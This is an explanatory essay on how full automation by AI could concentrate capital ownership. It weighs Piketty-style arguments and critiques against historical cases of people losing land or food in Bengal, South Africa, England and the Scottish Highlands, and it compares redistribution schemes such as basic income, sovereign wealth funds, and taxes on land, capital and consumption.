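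Ownership of private companies is more concentrated still, since ordinary investors usually can't buy into them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Trammell and Patel attributed this to the growing importance of secret technology, which small investors can't easily value and companies don't want to disclose. They thought the trend might continue, because if a few people held almost all the wealth, selling shares to everyone else would hardly be worth the effort. Trammell was less worried in the later interview. He pointed out that private firms were still less than a fifth of the market and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably sell shares to the public before long, as Anthropic has now done.

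### Why piling up capital has helped workers

Trammell is an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford, and Patel hosts a podcast. Their essay revisits the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality keeps growing unless wars or other shocks interrupt it. He reasoned that rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns, so their share of wealth increases. Trammell and Patel thought Piketty was wrong about the past but would probably be right about the future.

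In their view, the accumulation of capital has mostly corrected itself. A carpenter can use two hammers but has little use for a third. As hammers become plentiful, each one earns its owner less, while the carpenters who can use them become more valuable. They also compared capital to wells in a desert. Suppose a few families own the only ten wells, and each well earns £100 a year. If the families dig ten more and each well then earns £40, their total income falls from £1,000 to £800, and everyone else gets cheap water.

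Capital and labour are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable. The evidence that they have been complements is fairly strong. Trammell and Patel cited a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Capital's share of income in rich countries has also stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent for centuries. It has recently reached 44 per cent in American business outside farming, though Imas said accounting changes might explain the apparent fall in labour's share.

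This correction ends once robots can replace workers. New robots don't require people to work with them, so the number of robots can grow without making workers scarce. If people also keep finding uses for more robots, the robot owners' share of income approaches 100 per cent.

The families who start rich and save the most would then pull away from the rest. Suppose two families each have £1 million and earn 50 per cent a year on it. One saves 90 per cent of its income and the other 60 per cent, so their fortunes grow by 45 and 30 per cent a year. After 20 years, the first family is about nine times as rich as the second. With a return of 5 per cent, it would be only a third richer. The gap would also widen if richer families had access to better investments.

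Today new entrepreneurs can overtake rich families, and heirs often waste what they inherit. Trammell and Patel expected entrepreneurs to lose this opportunity once machines could start and run companies. Heirs could still waste their fortunes, and would then have no way to earn them back, but rich people might prevent this by setting up trusts that limit their descendants' spending. The largest fortunes would go to families that took enough investment risk to grow quickly, but not so much that they went bankrupt.

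### Would workers' share fall to nothing?

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objected in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a rising capital share need not reach 100 per cent. He described three possibilities. If capital and labour remain complements, capital's share stays at 30 to 40 per cent. If machines replace workers more easily, it might rise to 50, 60 or 70 per cent and then stop. It approaches 100 per cent only if labour becomes worthless or capital grows without limit. He thought Trammell and Patel had jumped to the third possibility and neglected the second.

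Albrecht doubted that capital would grow without limit. People keep investing only if the return covers the machine's loss in value plus a reward for waiting, which he put at 3 to 5 per cent a year. Rapid progress increases the loss because each new machine makes the old ones obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cited an estimate that AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value each year, compared with a traditional 5 to 10 per cent for capital in general. If savers want 4 per cent, a $100,000 robot has to earn $14,000 a year if it loses 10 per cent of its value annually, and $34,000 if it loses 30 per cent.

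This might not stop growth for long, since a robot that could build a copy of itself within a year would earn far more than $34,000. Albrecht acknowledged that robots building robots would push towards unlimited growth, and that the outcome depends on how large the effects are. He added that land could eventually limit growth. But a shortage of land wouldn't necessarily help workers, because the income might go to landowners instead, as Henry George predicted.

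His middle possibility still matters. If workers received 30 per cent of income because production needed them, owners couldn't abandon them without losing a lot. Workers could strike and use their bargaining power to demand laws that would protect them later. This stage might last for decades, or end quickly if the last few obstacles to full automation fell together.

Imas suggested that labour might also keep its value because people may continue to want some services from other people, even if machines could do the work. He called these services the relational sector. They include many mostly routine jobs, such as a doctor's, if patients will pay extra for a human to explain the diagnosis and comfort them. In one of his experiments, people bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they offered much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500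 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the price of the AI's print didn't change. Imas concluded that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist.

Trammell replied that machines would also produce many new things to buy. A medieval Mongolian economist might have expected people to tire of horses, yurts and yogurt and spend all their extra money on singers, but people found other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. He also argued that some people never feel they have enough capital, and that because they save the most, in the long run they own most of the wealth and their preferences determine what the economy produces. Imas answered that people usually accumulate money to win admiration and eventually spend it. But he had no reply to the possibility that a few exceptions could come to dominate the economy, and he stressed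 that economists lack the data to make firm predictions.

Even if Imas is right, a small group of owners could give such work to only a few of the outsiders.

### Can extreme inequality stay harmless?

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally food is distributed, not whether people have enough to survive. If one islander has a million units of food and the other 99 have 100 each, the coefficient is 0.98, yet everybody has far more than the 0.4 units they need to survive. If ten people have 0.8 units each and the other 90 have 0.3, the coefficient is only 0.13, but those 90 are starving.

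In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz saw nothing wrong with one person owning a galaxy if everyone else could live in peace on the equivalent of $10 million a year. Much of his reply concerned AI systems that escape human control, but he also questioned the assumption that governments would respect property rights forever and on any scale. If they didn't, voters might confiscate the largest fortunes, or the owners of those fortunes might ignore villagers' titles to useful land.

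Mowshowitz accepted one strong objection to inequality, which is that wealth soon becomes power. He quoted the investor Paul Graham, who feared that rich people would tilt elections, buy pardons and take over news media. Graham used to say that technology billionaires didn't do this, but he could no longer say so.

Such influence is limited today. A donor may win a tax cut or a weaker regulation, but officials have to carry it out, and voters can remove the politicians who agreed to it. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued that these limits could disappear together. If AI replaced officials and soldiers and made revolts easy to prevent, there would be little to force leaders to respect election results.

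Scott Alexander thought the danger was small. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he described rule by a few rich owners as a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and enormous abundance, and he thought everyone would be fine even then. He reasoned that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, and that a tenth of a fortune measured in galaxies would make everybody rich.

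The joke depends on Amodei, or someone equally generous, ending up with a vast fortune and still controlling it. Even then, a lone donor's help might come too late, or the other owners might block it.

Alexander made a better argument in an earlier essay, Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Voters who tolerate rich entrepreneurs today might be less patient with immortal, unemployed plutocrats, and could tax them until the gap closed. He thought this quite likely. If several companies and the government all had powerful AI, perhaps no single group would be strong enough to stop the voters. He also described how two people could be extremely unequal without either being poor. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million, while a neighbour who spent it all would have only the next payment.

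Several things would have to happen before extreme inequality turned into exclusion.

| Step towards exclusion | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders lose their wages | Some work still needs people, or customers prefer them |
| Owners hold almost all shares and machines | Outsiders already have enough assets to live on |
| Owners control the land, energy and food as well | Farmers and towns keep secure access to their own |
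| Owners can block taxes and public support | Elections still decide who makes the laws |
| Owners can ignore or direct the police and army | Elected governments and courts keep command of them |
| Owners decide not to share | Sympathy, religious duty or a wish for admiration |

Trammell and Patel's argument covers the first two steps. Those steps would put outsiders in serious danger but wouldn't determine what happened to them. The steps can reinforce each other, since people with most of the money can buy land and pay lobbyists. Owners who had bought all the land wouldn't need to take command of the army, because the law would already favor them.

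The fourth step matters most because voters who can still tax the owners can make up for lost wages and missing savings. Mowshowitz expected massive redistribution if democratic control survived. If a small group took control, he thought it would probably share some of its wealth but would want to keep its power. Governments might still send people money, but "once those people have no leverage it is charity".

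## What happened in the past when people lost access to land or food?

No society has ever been fully automated, but many people have lost their land, or the means to buy food, to others whom the law supported. Their fate depended largely on whether anyone still wanted their work.

### How people starve when there is food

In *Poverty and Famines*, the economist Amartya Sen (1981) pointed out that people can starve even when there is enough food for everyone. To explain who starves, he looked at what each person has a recognised right to, which he called their entitlements. For example, a man may own a loaf because he bought it with money from selling an umbrella, which he made from bamboo grown in a grove his father left him. Sen was describing the rules that a society enforces, whether or not they are fair.

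A person's exchange entitlement is everything they could get by trading what they own or using it to produce something. If none of these possibilities includes enough food, they will starve unless somebody gives them some. The landless islanders in case D were in this position once the robots arrived, because they owned only their labour.

Sen listed several ways this can happen without a fall in the food supply. People may lose their jobs, wages may lag behind prices, or other groups may grow richer and bid up the price of food. State benefits count as entitlements too. Sen thought rich countries avoided famine because of social security, not their high average incomes. Without social security, he argued, the unemployment of the time would have caused widespread starvation in Britain and America.

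### Bengal in 1943

Sen's best-known example is the famine in Bengal, then a province of British India. Over two million people died of starvation and disease, according to History Ireland's *Demographic crisis*. Japan had conquered neighbouring Burma in 1942, and Calcutta had become a centre of war production. In December 1942 a maund of rice (about 82 pounds) cost 13 or 14 rupees there. By the following August it cost 37 rupees, and in October it reportedly cost 80 in Chittagong and 105 in Dacca.

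Sen took the wages of unskilled farm workers from the log books of a farm and a dairy in Birbhum district. The last column below shows the wage divided by the price of rice. A seer is about two pounds.

| | Daily wage (rupees) | Price of a seer of rice (rupees) | Rice that a day's wage bought (seers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 2.6 |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| May 1943 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.6 |
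| December 1943 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 2.1 |

Wages in May 1943 were about a third higher than before the crisis, but they bought only a quarter as much rice. A labourer who found work for the day could buy about 1.3 pounds of rice for the whole family. People who sold other goods or services to buy rice also suffered. By the summer, a barber had to give more than five haircuts to buy the rice that one haircut used to buy. Fishermen also lost their boats, because the government removed any that an invading army might use.

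Sen thought the price rise began with the war. The government printed money to pay for heavy spending, so soldiers, builders and factory workers had more to spend on food. Farmers and traders then held rice back because they expected the price to keep rising, and other provinces banned exports to Bengal. Farm labourers mostly had no share in the wartime boom.

In a survey of 386 villages, 9.6 per cent of fishing families and 4.6 per cent of farm labourers became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, but only 1.3 per cent of peasants and sharecroppers, who farm someone else's land for a share of the crop. Sharecroppers were often as poor as labourers in normal times, but they were paid in rice. Someone living on a fixed cash payment from the state would face the same danger as the labourers if owners of robots bid up the price of food.

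During the Bengal famine of 1943, Calcutta's workers fared much better than farm labourers. The provincial government gave the city workers' food supply a very high priority because of the war, and official schemes guaranteed food to more than a million employees and their dependants. Farm labourers were the largest group among the dead, even though Bengal's farms produced the largest rice crop in the province's history that year. The authorities protected the people whose work they needed most. Under full automation, they would need nobody's work, so nobody would have this protection.

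### How short was food?

Sen's claim that Bengal had enough food is more controversial. Using official figures, he calculated that the 1943 rice supply was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 per cent above the 1941 supply, when there was no famine. After he added wheat and allowed for population growth, the supply per person was still 9 per cent higher than in 1941.

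Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, concluded that Bengal had a serious food shortage during the famine of 1943, though its exact size is unknown. A cyclone and a fungus had damaged the winter rice crop of 1942, and officials did not recognise the fungus damage until about April 1943. In February 1943 a minister put the year's rice production at 6.9 million tons, when the province needed 9.3 million. A leading merchant thought the shortage was only a million tons. Either shortage was dangerous, because even a normal crop of 9 million tons provided fewer than 2,000 calories a day for each adult man or the equivalent.

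If Bengal had enough rice, people must have been hiding a lot of it. The government was convinced they were and sent officials to search. In the countryside, the officials found little rice beyond what people needed for themselves. In August 1943, 2,850 officers searched 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah and found enough rice to feed Calcutta for about a month. Ó Gráda also noted that prices would have fallen further after the good harvest at the end of 1943 if traders had been releasing large hoards.

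He blamed the famine mainly on wartime priorities. The British war cabinet knew about the shortage but repeatedly refused to divert enough ships to bring grain to India. Sen also criticized the government for failing to obtain more food, and thought it didn't see the famine approaching because it was fixated on total supply. The dispute continues. In *Ethical and Economic Problems with Elahi’s Paper*, a reply to another economist, Bowbrick (2026) firmly rejected the suggestion that the dispute is mainly about words.

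Ó Gráda's evidence makes Bengal a poor example of mass starvation amid plenty, but entitlements still help to explain who went hungry, whatever the size of the shortage. A shortage alone can't explain why fishermen became destitute at seven times the rate of peasants, or why Calcutta's factory workers ate while villagers starved. Ó Gráda also found that the districts where farm output fell most did not have the largest increases in deaths, which he took as some support for Sen's approach.

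### Selling land to buy rice

Many Bengalis who owned a little land lost it. According to Ó Gráda, people sold or otherwise transferred land 1.7 million times in 1943, and 23 per cent of families had to sell or mortgage some or all of their rice fields. So many people were selling at once that land prices didn't keep up with the cost of living, let alone with the price of rice. A small field therefore protects its owner less than case D suggests if the owner has to sell it to get through one bad year.

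*1930-1943* (Paul, 2024), an economic study of the decade before the 1943 famine, found that areas where more smallholders had sold land in distress during the 1930s tended to suffer more in the famine. Many of these smallholders had become sharecroppers and fallen into debt to their landlords. The data are too poor to prove that the sales made the famine worse, but they are consistent with the possibility that people can lose their land some years before they go hungry.

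### What ended the famine?

The government never declared a famine. A declaration would have required it to provide relief and paid work under the Famine Code of 1883, and the governor said he didn't have enough food for the rations. Charities and later the government ran kitchens in Calcutta, and more grain arrived from other provinces late in the year. The good autumn harvest and the outstanding winter one ended the worst of the hunger, but epidemics kept killing people in 1944.

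Fully automated farms could easily grow enough food for relief, which would remove the governor's excuse, but someone would still have to decide to hand it out. Sen later argued that famines are unlikely in democracies because a free press and the fear of losing elections force governments to act. Ó Gráda cited a study by Besley and Burgess, who found that Indian states with more newspaper readers and more competitive politics gave more generous disaster relief. In 1943, the ministers who controlled the ships were in London, where Bengalis had no vote, and wartime censorship limited what newspapers could print. Under full automation, votes and newspapers would still help as long as whoever controlled the food had to obey elected governments.

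### Land and the supply of workers

Many people who took land from others did so partly to get workers. Karl Marx made this point in *Capital* (1867) with a story from Edward Gibbon Wakefield, an English promoter of colonies. A Mr Peel took a party of workers, with provisions and equipment worth £50,000, to the Swan River in Western Australia. Land was so easy to get there that the workers left to set up on their own, and Peel had no servant to make his bed or fetch him water. Wakefield wanted colonial governments to charge a high price for land, so that new arrivals would have to work for wages for some years before they could buy any. Marx saw this as an admission that employers depend on workers having no land.

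If Peel had brought robots, he could have done without the workers. Full automation would therefore remove one old motive for dispossessing people, which was to force them to look for jobs. But owners who wanted the land itself would have no use for the people living on it.

### South Africa's Natives Land Act

South Africa's government applied Wakefield's principle much more harshly with the Natives Land Act of 1913. The Act set aside 7 per cent of the country as reserves for Africans, who could not own land anywhere else. South African History Online's *Intervention from Above* explains that these already overcrowded reserves were to supply migrant workers to the mines and towns. The Act was also meant to remove Africans who rented land from white owners and farmed it independently. They could stay only as wage workers or as labour tenants, who worked for the landowner in return for a place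 to live and farm.

Many of these farmers had been doing well. Fourie recounts in *What did Sol Plaatje Find on his Journey through South Africa?* that black sharecroppers grew large surpluses of maize, and some rented out the oxen that ploughed white farmers' fields. Some historians think white farmers and mine owners supported the Act because people who could live well from farming had less reason to work for them. White farmers were also losing workers to the mines and cities, which paid more, according to the Mail & Guardian.

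In the island example, 90 people have 90 acres and each grows 1 unit of food, so an employer has to offer more than that to attract anyone. If such a law confines them to 7 acres, they can grow only about 0.28 units each. They need 0.4 to live, so some of them will accept any job that pays a little more than subsistence. This makes the employer richer without raising the island's output.

Bundy (2013), in *Centenary of the 1913 Land Act*, stressed that the Act followed generations of conquest and wrote existing practices into law. An earlier law in the Cape Colony had limited how much land an African could hold and let only one heir inherit it. Whites Writing Whiteness' *'Natives' Land Act, 1913* describes the intention as pushing the growing number of people the land couldn't support into wage work.

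Wage work kept many of the dispossessed alive and gave them some power, because the mines and factories could not run without them. Strikes by black workers added to the pressure that ended white rule. Parliament repealed the Act in 1991, 78 years after it was passed, and black South Africans first voted in a national election in 1994. But Bundy's *Casting a long shadow* argues that the Act still shapes the country's poverty and inequality. Under full automation, people confined to reserves would have no wages and could not apply pressure by striking. A new government could still return their land if it controlled the police and army, but people who couldn't feed themselves could hardly survive such a long wait.

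### English enclosure

Enclosure in England raised both output and inequality. In much of the country, farmers owned narrow strips scattered across large open fields, and villagers shared pastures and marshes. Between 1750 and 1830, Parliament passed thousands of acts, each dividing a parish's land into separate private farms. The owners of three-quarters of the land by value could get such an act even if all the smaller owners opposed it.

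Parishes that chose enclosure may have differed from the others to begin with, so a simple comparison could mislead. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) addresses this problem by using differences in how strictly committees of MPs checked enclosure petitions. For each parish, it measures how often Parliament approved petitions from nearby parishes that would have faced a similar committee. Stricter committees made a parish less likely to be enclosed, for reasons that had little to do with its soil or its farmers.

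One study found that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 per cent in parishes whose decision to enclose depended on their chances of getting Parliament's approval. Many other parishes had less to gain, often because they had already enclosed some of their land, so the average effect across all parishes was roughly 10 per cent. Farmers in enclosed parishes could adopt better crop rotations more easily because they no longer needed their neighbours' agreement, and they also got better roads. In separate data on land owned by charities, enclosure raised rents by about 25 per cent of their average level.

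Enclosure also raised the Gini coefficient for the value of landholdings by 0.22, a very large increase given an average of 0.74. Some villagers could not prove their rights to the commons, and some rights earned no compensation. Owners also had to pay for enclosure, and those who couldn't borrow might have to sell their land. In Northamptonshire, the number of small landowners fell by 21 per cent in parishes that enclosed and didn't change in the others, according to a Cato Institute summary of the research. Marx called enclosure a form of robbery that helped supply industry with workers by "setting free" the rural population.

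The evidence partly supports him. People left enclosed parishes in larger numbers, and those who left were more likely to go to industrial areas than migrants from other parishes were. But they were no more likely to work in manufacturing, and Heldring and colleagues thought they went to industrial areas mostly because they already lived nearby. Within enclosed parishes, manufacturing's share of workers rose by about a third.

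People who lost land could therefore look for other work, however badly it paid. Those who found none could turn to the Poor Law, which required each parish to support its own destitute people through a tax on local property. In 1834 Parliament made this relief much harsher by trying to restrict it to people who would enter a workhouse. Farmers who paid the tax had some interest in keeping labourers alive through the winter because they would need them at harvest. Full automation would eliminate jobs in factories as well as on farms. A property tax could still pay for relief, but the people who paid it would not need the recipients' labour.

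### The Highland Clearances

The closest precedent for the scenario is the Highland Clearances, in which Scottish landlords removed tenants from whole districts between about 1760 and 1860. Landlords had once valued tenants as fighting men, but after the British state broke the clans' military power in 1746, landlords increasingly valued their estates for the income. The market for wool and mutton grew as Britain's towns and factories did.

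Sheep farming needed very few workers. According to the historian Devine (1987), contemporaries thought one shepherd could look after 600 sheep. The county of Sutherland had about 15,000 sheep in 1811 and 130,000 in 1820. At that ratio, 130,000 sheep would have needed about 217 shepherds. Between about 1810 and 1825, the landlords moved an estimated 8,000 to 9,000 people from the interior to the coast. The sheep farmers wanted the low ground where these people lived and grew crops, because the flocks needed it to survive the winter.

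The tenants had little legal protection. Most held their land from year to year without a lease, and on some estates a third to a half of the people were subtenants who paid nothing directly to the landlord. A landlord could evict them with only a writ from the local sheriff court. The tenants were priced out as well as excluded, because sheep farmers from the south could pay more for the land than they could, and the courts enforced the landlord's choice.

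On the west coast and the islands, the landlords' behaviour changed when they stopped needing workers. In the early nineteenth century they made money from kelp, an alkali that workers extracted from seaweed for soap and glass factories. By 1815 the industry employed 25,000 to 30,000 people. Landlords divided their land into tiny plots, called crofts, to house these workers and fishermen. In the 1820s the chemical industry and a change in the salt tax ruined the kelp trade, while the population kept growing. Landlords came to see many of these people as "redundant" and feared the cost of feeding them when crops failed. From about 1840 they increasingly tried to get rid of them altogether.

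Some landlords tried hard to resettle the people they moved, while others refused people food during famines to make them leave. Devine also stressed that the Highlands were very poor before the Clearances. In the south and east, where the new farms grew crops as well as raising animals, many displaced people found work nearby. *Cruelty, Grievance, Denial* (2007), in the Dublin Review of Books, discusses a book by the historian Eric Richards, who saw the Clearances as one of several painful attempts to deal with a growing population on infertile land. Owners of automated production would have less excuse, because they would have far more to share.

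Emigration was the main escape. During the potato famines of 1846–56, landlords and charities helped an estimated 16,000 people to leave. These people often faced eviction whether or not they accepted a passage to North America or Australia. Emigrants could start again because other places had jobs or land that colonists were taking from its earlier inhabitants. Under full automation, no country would need emigrants' labour, so emigration would help only if another country gave them land or an income.

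Protest and public sympathy eventually brought crofters legal protection. Newspapers had reported the evictions of the 1850s widely, and many crofters gained the vote in 1884. Two years later, the Crofters' Holdings Act gave them secure possession of their crofts. A similar law could protect farmers from owners of robots, since it would depend on courts and police rather than on anyone's need for workers. But the 1886 Act came a generation after the main evictions and did nothing for families who had already left.

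## Which arrangements would give everyone a share of automated output?

The Crofters' Act gave people secure use of land. Other laws could give people a share of what land and machines produce, so they could live without farming. Trammell and Ho ranked the main proposals by how much control citizens would have over the capital that earns most of the income, and the table starts with the least.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who holds the assets | How owners could end it |
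|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Owners, by choice | Owners | Stop giving |
| Universal basic income | Owners, through taxes | Owners | Get the government to cut the payments |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Companies or taxpayers at first, then the fund's own returns | The state | Get the government to keep the returns or sell the shares |
| Universal basic capital | Companies or taxpayers, when people receive their assets | Each citizen | Buy people's shares, withhold dividends or change the law |

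All four arrangements could work even if nobody needed the recipients' labour, as pensions do now. But if the owners commanded the police and army, they could end any of them.

### Cash, public funds and private shares

Under full automation, the owners would pay nearly all the taxes that fund a universal basic income (UBI), but they would still own the machines. Citizens could influence the machines only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate the companies. Trammell and Ho assumed that the payment would be a percentage of national output, so that it would grow with the economy. A fixed sum could lose its buying power, as the cash wages of Bengal's farm labourers did when the price of rice rose. If the owners gained control of the legislature, they could end the payments with a single vote, and people without savings would have nothing to live on.

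A government could also provide housing, food and other necessities directly, which Trammell and Ho called universal basic services. Norway and Sweden already provide many services this way, but they don't give everyone food and housing. Direct provision would protect people from rising prices, though a hostile government could withdraw it as easily as cash.

A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, so the state can vote on what companies do and collect dividends even from companies that move abroad. But citizens still rely on the government to pass the money on. Equatorial Guinea's rulers controlled the country's oil income and kept most of it, so a public fund helps people outside the owning group only if they can hold the government to account.

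With universal basic capital, each person owns assets directly, such as shares in an index fund, which holds small stakes in many companies. Taking these shares back would be harder than cutting a payment, because the group that owns automated production would have to attack the property law that also protects its own shares. But citizens might sell their shares, like the islander in case D who gave up an acre for 5 units, so the government might have to restrict sales. Founders could also keep the votes for themselves, pay no dividends, or issue new shares that shrink everyone else's portion. Trammell and Ho suggested that small shareholders might have a veto over some company decisions. Because a veto is only a legal right, they also considered shut-off switches.

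In some ways, a public fund might give citizens more control than shares of their own. Millions of small shareholders would struggle to agree on how to vote, but one large fund could press a company to change its behaviour.

Governments could instead hand out cash and let people buy shares or a family farm with it. Trammell and Ho gave several reasons why cash might not be enough. People who are used to living on wages might save too little. A large fund could invest in private companies that small savers can't buy into. And one person's capital might protect other people, because a few rich owners with armies of drones would find it harder to dominate a society where many people own machines. The last reason matters most here, because a UBI could keep everyone well fed while a few people came to hold all the power.

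### Meade's property-owning democracy

James Meade compared four remedies in 1964. Trade unions could push wages up, but employers would then hire fewer people. A welfare state could tax the rich to support the poor, but he worried that high taxes would discourage work, saving and risk-taking. A "property-owning democracy" would keep property private, with everyone owning a reasonable amount of it. A socialist state would own the property itself and could pay out the profits. Meade favoured a mixture of the last two.

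Ownership matters more as automation advances. By Meade's formula, once nobody earns a wage, a group's share of all income equals its share of property income. Unions could no longer help then, but spreading ownership still could. If the richest 5 per cent's share of property income fell from 66 to 20 per cent, their share of all income would also fall to 20 per cent.

Meade wanted to tax gifts and inheritances according to how much each recipient got, which would encourage rich people to divide their fortunes among many heirs. He also wanted to help people with little property acquire more, through funds that pooled small savings, employee share schemes, and the sale of council homes to their tenants. Full automation would leave no employees to join a share scheme, but pooled funds could still work. Trammell and Patel made similar suggestions, such as letting banks invest savers' deposits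 more freely and making it easier for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public.

In *Agathotopia* (1989), Meade proposed that the state own about half of the nation's capital, leave private managers to run the companies, and pay everyone a "social dividend" from the returns.

In a property-owning democracy, the government would have to keep taxing large fortunes, because people who save more or invest better would become richer than others. Like a UBI, the arrangement would therefore depend on elected governments. Its advantage is that no small group would start out rich enough to buy control of the government, if ownership was widespread before full automation arrived.

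### Taxing land

In case D, landowners collect 500 units of rent after the robots arrive. If the government took all of this rent in tax and shared it equally among the 100 islanders, each would receive 5 units, five times what an islander with one acre had before the robots. A landless worker's income would rise from 0.05 units to 5.05, the same as it would be if everyone owned an acre. Robot owners would keep their 495 units, and the harvest would not shrink.

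Henry George proposed a tax of this kind, but it would raise much less today than it does on the island. A land tax cannot exceed the rent, because nobody would want to own a field that rents for £100 a year and is taxed at £110. The same limit applies to a whole country, so taxes on natural resources cannot raise more than the resource share of income, which Trammell and Patel put at no more than about 5 per cent worldwide. If average income is £40,000, a tax that took the full 5 per cent would pay each person £2,000 a year.

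The limit is higher if the tax includes urban land, which a government can tax heavily because a large group of people can't easily move away together. Land under business parks might also be valuable after automation. But tax officials often can't separate the value of land from the value of improvements to it, since a farm and its irrigation system sell for a single price.

Trammell and Patel concluded that resource taxes could provide a basic level of revenue but would not stop inequality from growing. That revenue might be enough to keep people alive. If output per person grew twentyfold and the resource share stayed at 5 per cent, the £2,000 payment would become £40,000. The tax could raise more if land became so scarce that its share rose, which is also when outsiders would be in the greatest danger of being priced out. A land tax therefore protects people well against rising rents,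 but it does not tax the fortunes people make from robots.

Land is also easy to tax because owners can't hide it or take it abroad. They could still repeal the tax if they controlled the government, and high rents would give them a strong motive to do so.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel argued that wealth and power would stay widely spread only under a high, progressive tax on capital, one that takes a larger percentage from richer people. They thought that, as long as democracy lasted, full automation would make such taxes easier to justify. Governments would no longer need to reward hard work or entrepreneurship, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than earnings.

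A flat tax, which takes the same percentage from everyone, wouldn't stop the gap between fortunes from widening. In the earlier example, two families' fortunes grew by 45 and 30 per cent a year because the first saved more of its income than the second. Taxing both families' incomes at a fifth would slow that growth to 36 and 24 per cent, and the gap would still widen. But if the government took a third of the first family's income and nothing from the second, both fortunes would grow by 30 per cent.

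Taxing capital to share automated output would slow growth, because when robots build robots, the economy grows only as fast as people reinvest. Taxes on capital discourage saving today too, but they don't permanently slow growth in rich countries, where it now comes mainly from labour-saving technology.

For example, suppose that machines earn 50 per cent a year and their owners reinvest 80 per cent of this income. The economy then grows by 40 per cent a year and is about 840 times larger after 20 years. If a tax takes a fifth of the income and the people who receive it spend it all, growth falls to 32 per cent and the economy becomes only about 260 times larger, less than a third of the size it could have been. But the public's fifth would be about 50 times the whole economy's original income, so outsiders would be far better off than if they had no share of the larger economy.

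Trammell and Patel thought inheritance taxes might discourage saving less. They cited research suggesting that about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. A government could tax large inheritances and add to small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. It could also require rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American law requires of charitable foundations, so that the keenest savers' wealth couldn't outgrow everyone else's. And it might have to limit how fast people could spend their capital, because anyone who used it up could never earn it back.

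More radically, the state could own all the capital and share the returns equally. Trammell and Patel noted that this would not require central planning, because AI managers could run competing companies on the state's behalf. However, whoever controlled the state would control every machine, and outsiders would depend entirely on being able to vote them out.

### Taxing what people spend

In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel described a tax that would not slow growth. In an economy where output is proportional to capital, the government could tax all spending at the same rate and pay everyone an equal share of the revenue. The tax would not discourage saving, because people would pay the same rate whether they spent their money now or later.

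Suppose the tax takes 20 per cent of whatever people spend. A person with £100 can buy £80 worth of goods today, or invest the money at a 50 per cent return and buy £120 worth next year. Waiting still gives them 50 per cent more. If the tax took 20 per cent of investment income instead, the £100 would grow to only £140, and the reward for waiting would fall to 40 per cent.

The drawback is that the tax raises little from owners who reinvest most of their income. If they reinvest 90 per cent, a 20 per cent tax on the rest raises only 2 per cent of their income. In the version of case D where ten owners have everything, giving the 90 outsiders 1 unit each would require 90 of the island's 1,000 units. If the owners spent only 100 units on themselves, the government would have to take 90 per cent of that spending. Owners would pay more later, when they spent their fortunes, but outsiders need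 food before then.

Trammell and Patel also wrote that a flat consumption tax would still eventually leave all the capital with a few people. They concluded that a society worried about political power couldn't rely on such a tax alone. If the tax were progressive, rich people might delay spending until a friendlier government lowered the rate. A consumption tax could therefore pay for a UBI without slowing growth much, but the UBI would become less secure as the owners grew more powerful.

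### What Alaska and Norway pay out

Alaska's Permanent Fund has invested part of the state's oil revenue for 50 years and pays residents a yearly dividend. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill for a national fund, lists Alaska's dividends as $3,284 per person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The dividend fell by about 70 per cent in those three years and was never enough to live on.

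Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for that year's payments. The state's supreme court upheld the veto a year later, and legislators now weigh the dividend against schools and other public services in the annual budget. A government can therefore cut people's income without touching the fund.

Norway's fund is much larger, at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* It owns more than 2 per cent of all European shares. Money from the fund goes into the state budget and pays for public services. Under a 2001 rule, the government should spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, averaged over time. The government first estimated that return at 4 per cent a year, then lowered the estimate to 3 per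 cent in 2017. At 3 per cent, the fund can provide about $11,700 per citizen each year without shrinking.

The rule is a political commitment that has lasted because successive governments chose to respect it. Parliament can set it aside, and governments have spent more during crises. The fund invests only outside Norway, so its income depends on other countries continuing to honour its shares. Norwegians would be in danger if their own government abandoned the rule or if the foreign owners of automated production stopped honouring the fund's shares.

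Both funds took decades to build up from oil revenue. A fund that buys shares slowly might still be small when full automation arrives, so some of the 2026 proposals would take a large stake in AI companies at once.

### Half of the large AI companies

The most ambitious proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced as S. 4825 on 18 June. It would make AI companies pay a tax in shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, giving the public half the company and halving every existing shareholder's portion. Companies would owe the same tax on any shares they issued later.

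The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, large AI models or advanced robots. A company that also had other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business. The Treasury would receive half of each class of shares, including those with special voting rights. A founder who controls a company through shares with extra votes would therefore have to split those votes equally with the public.

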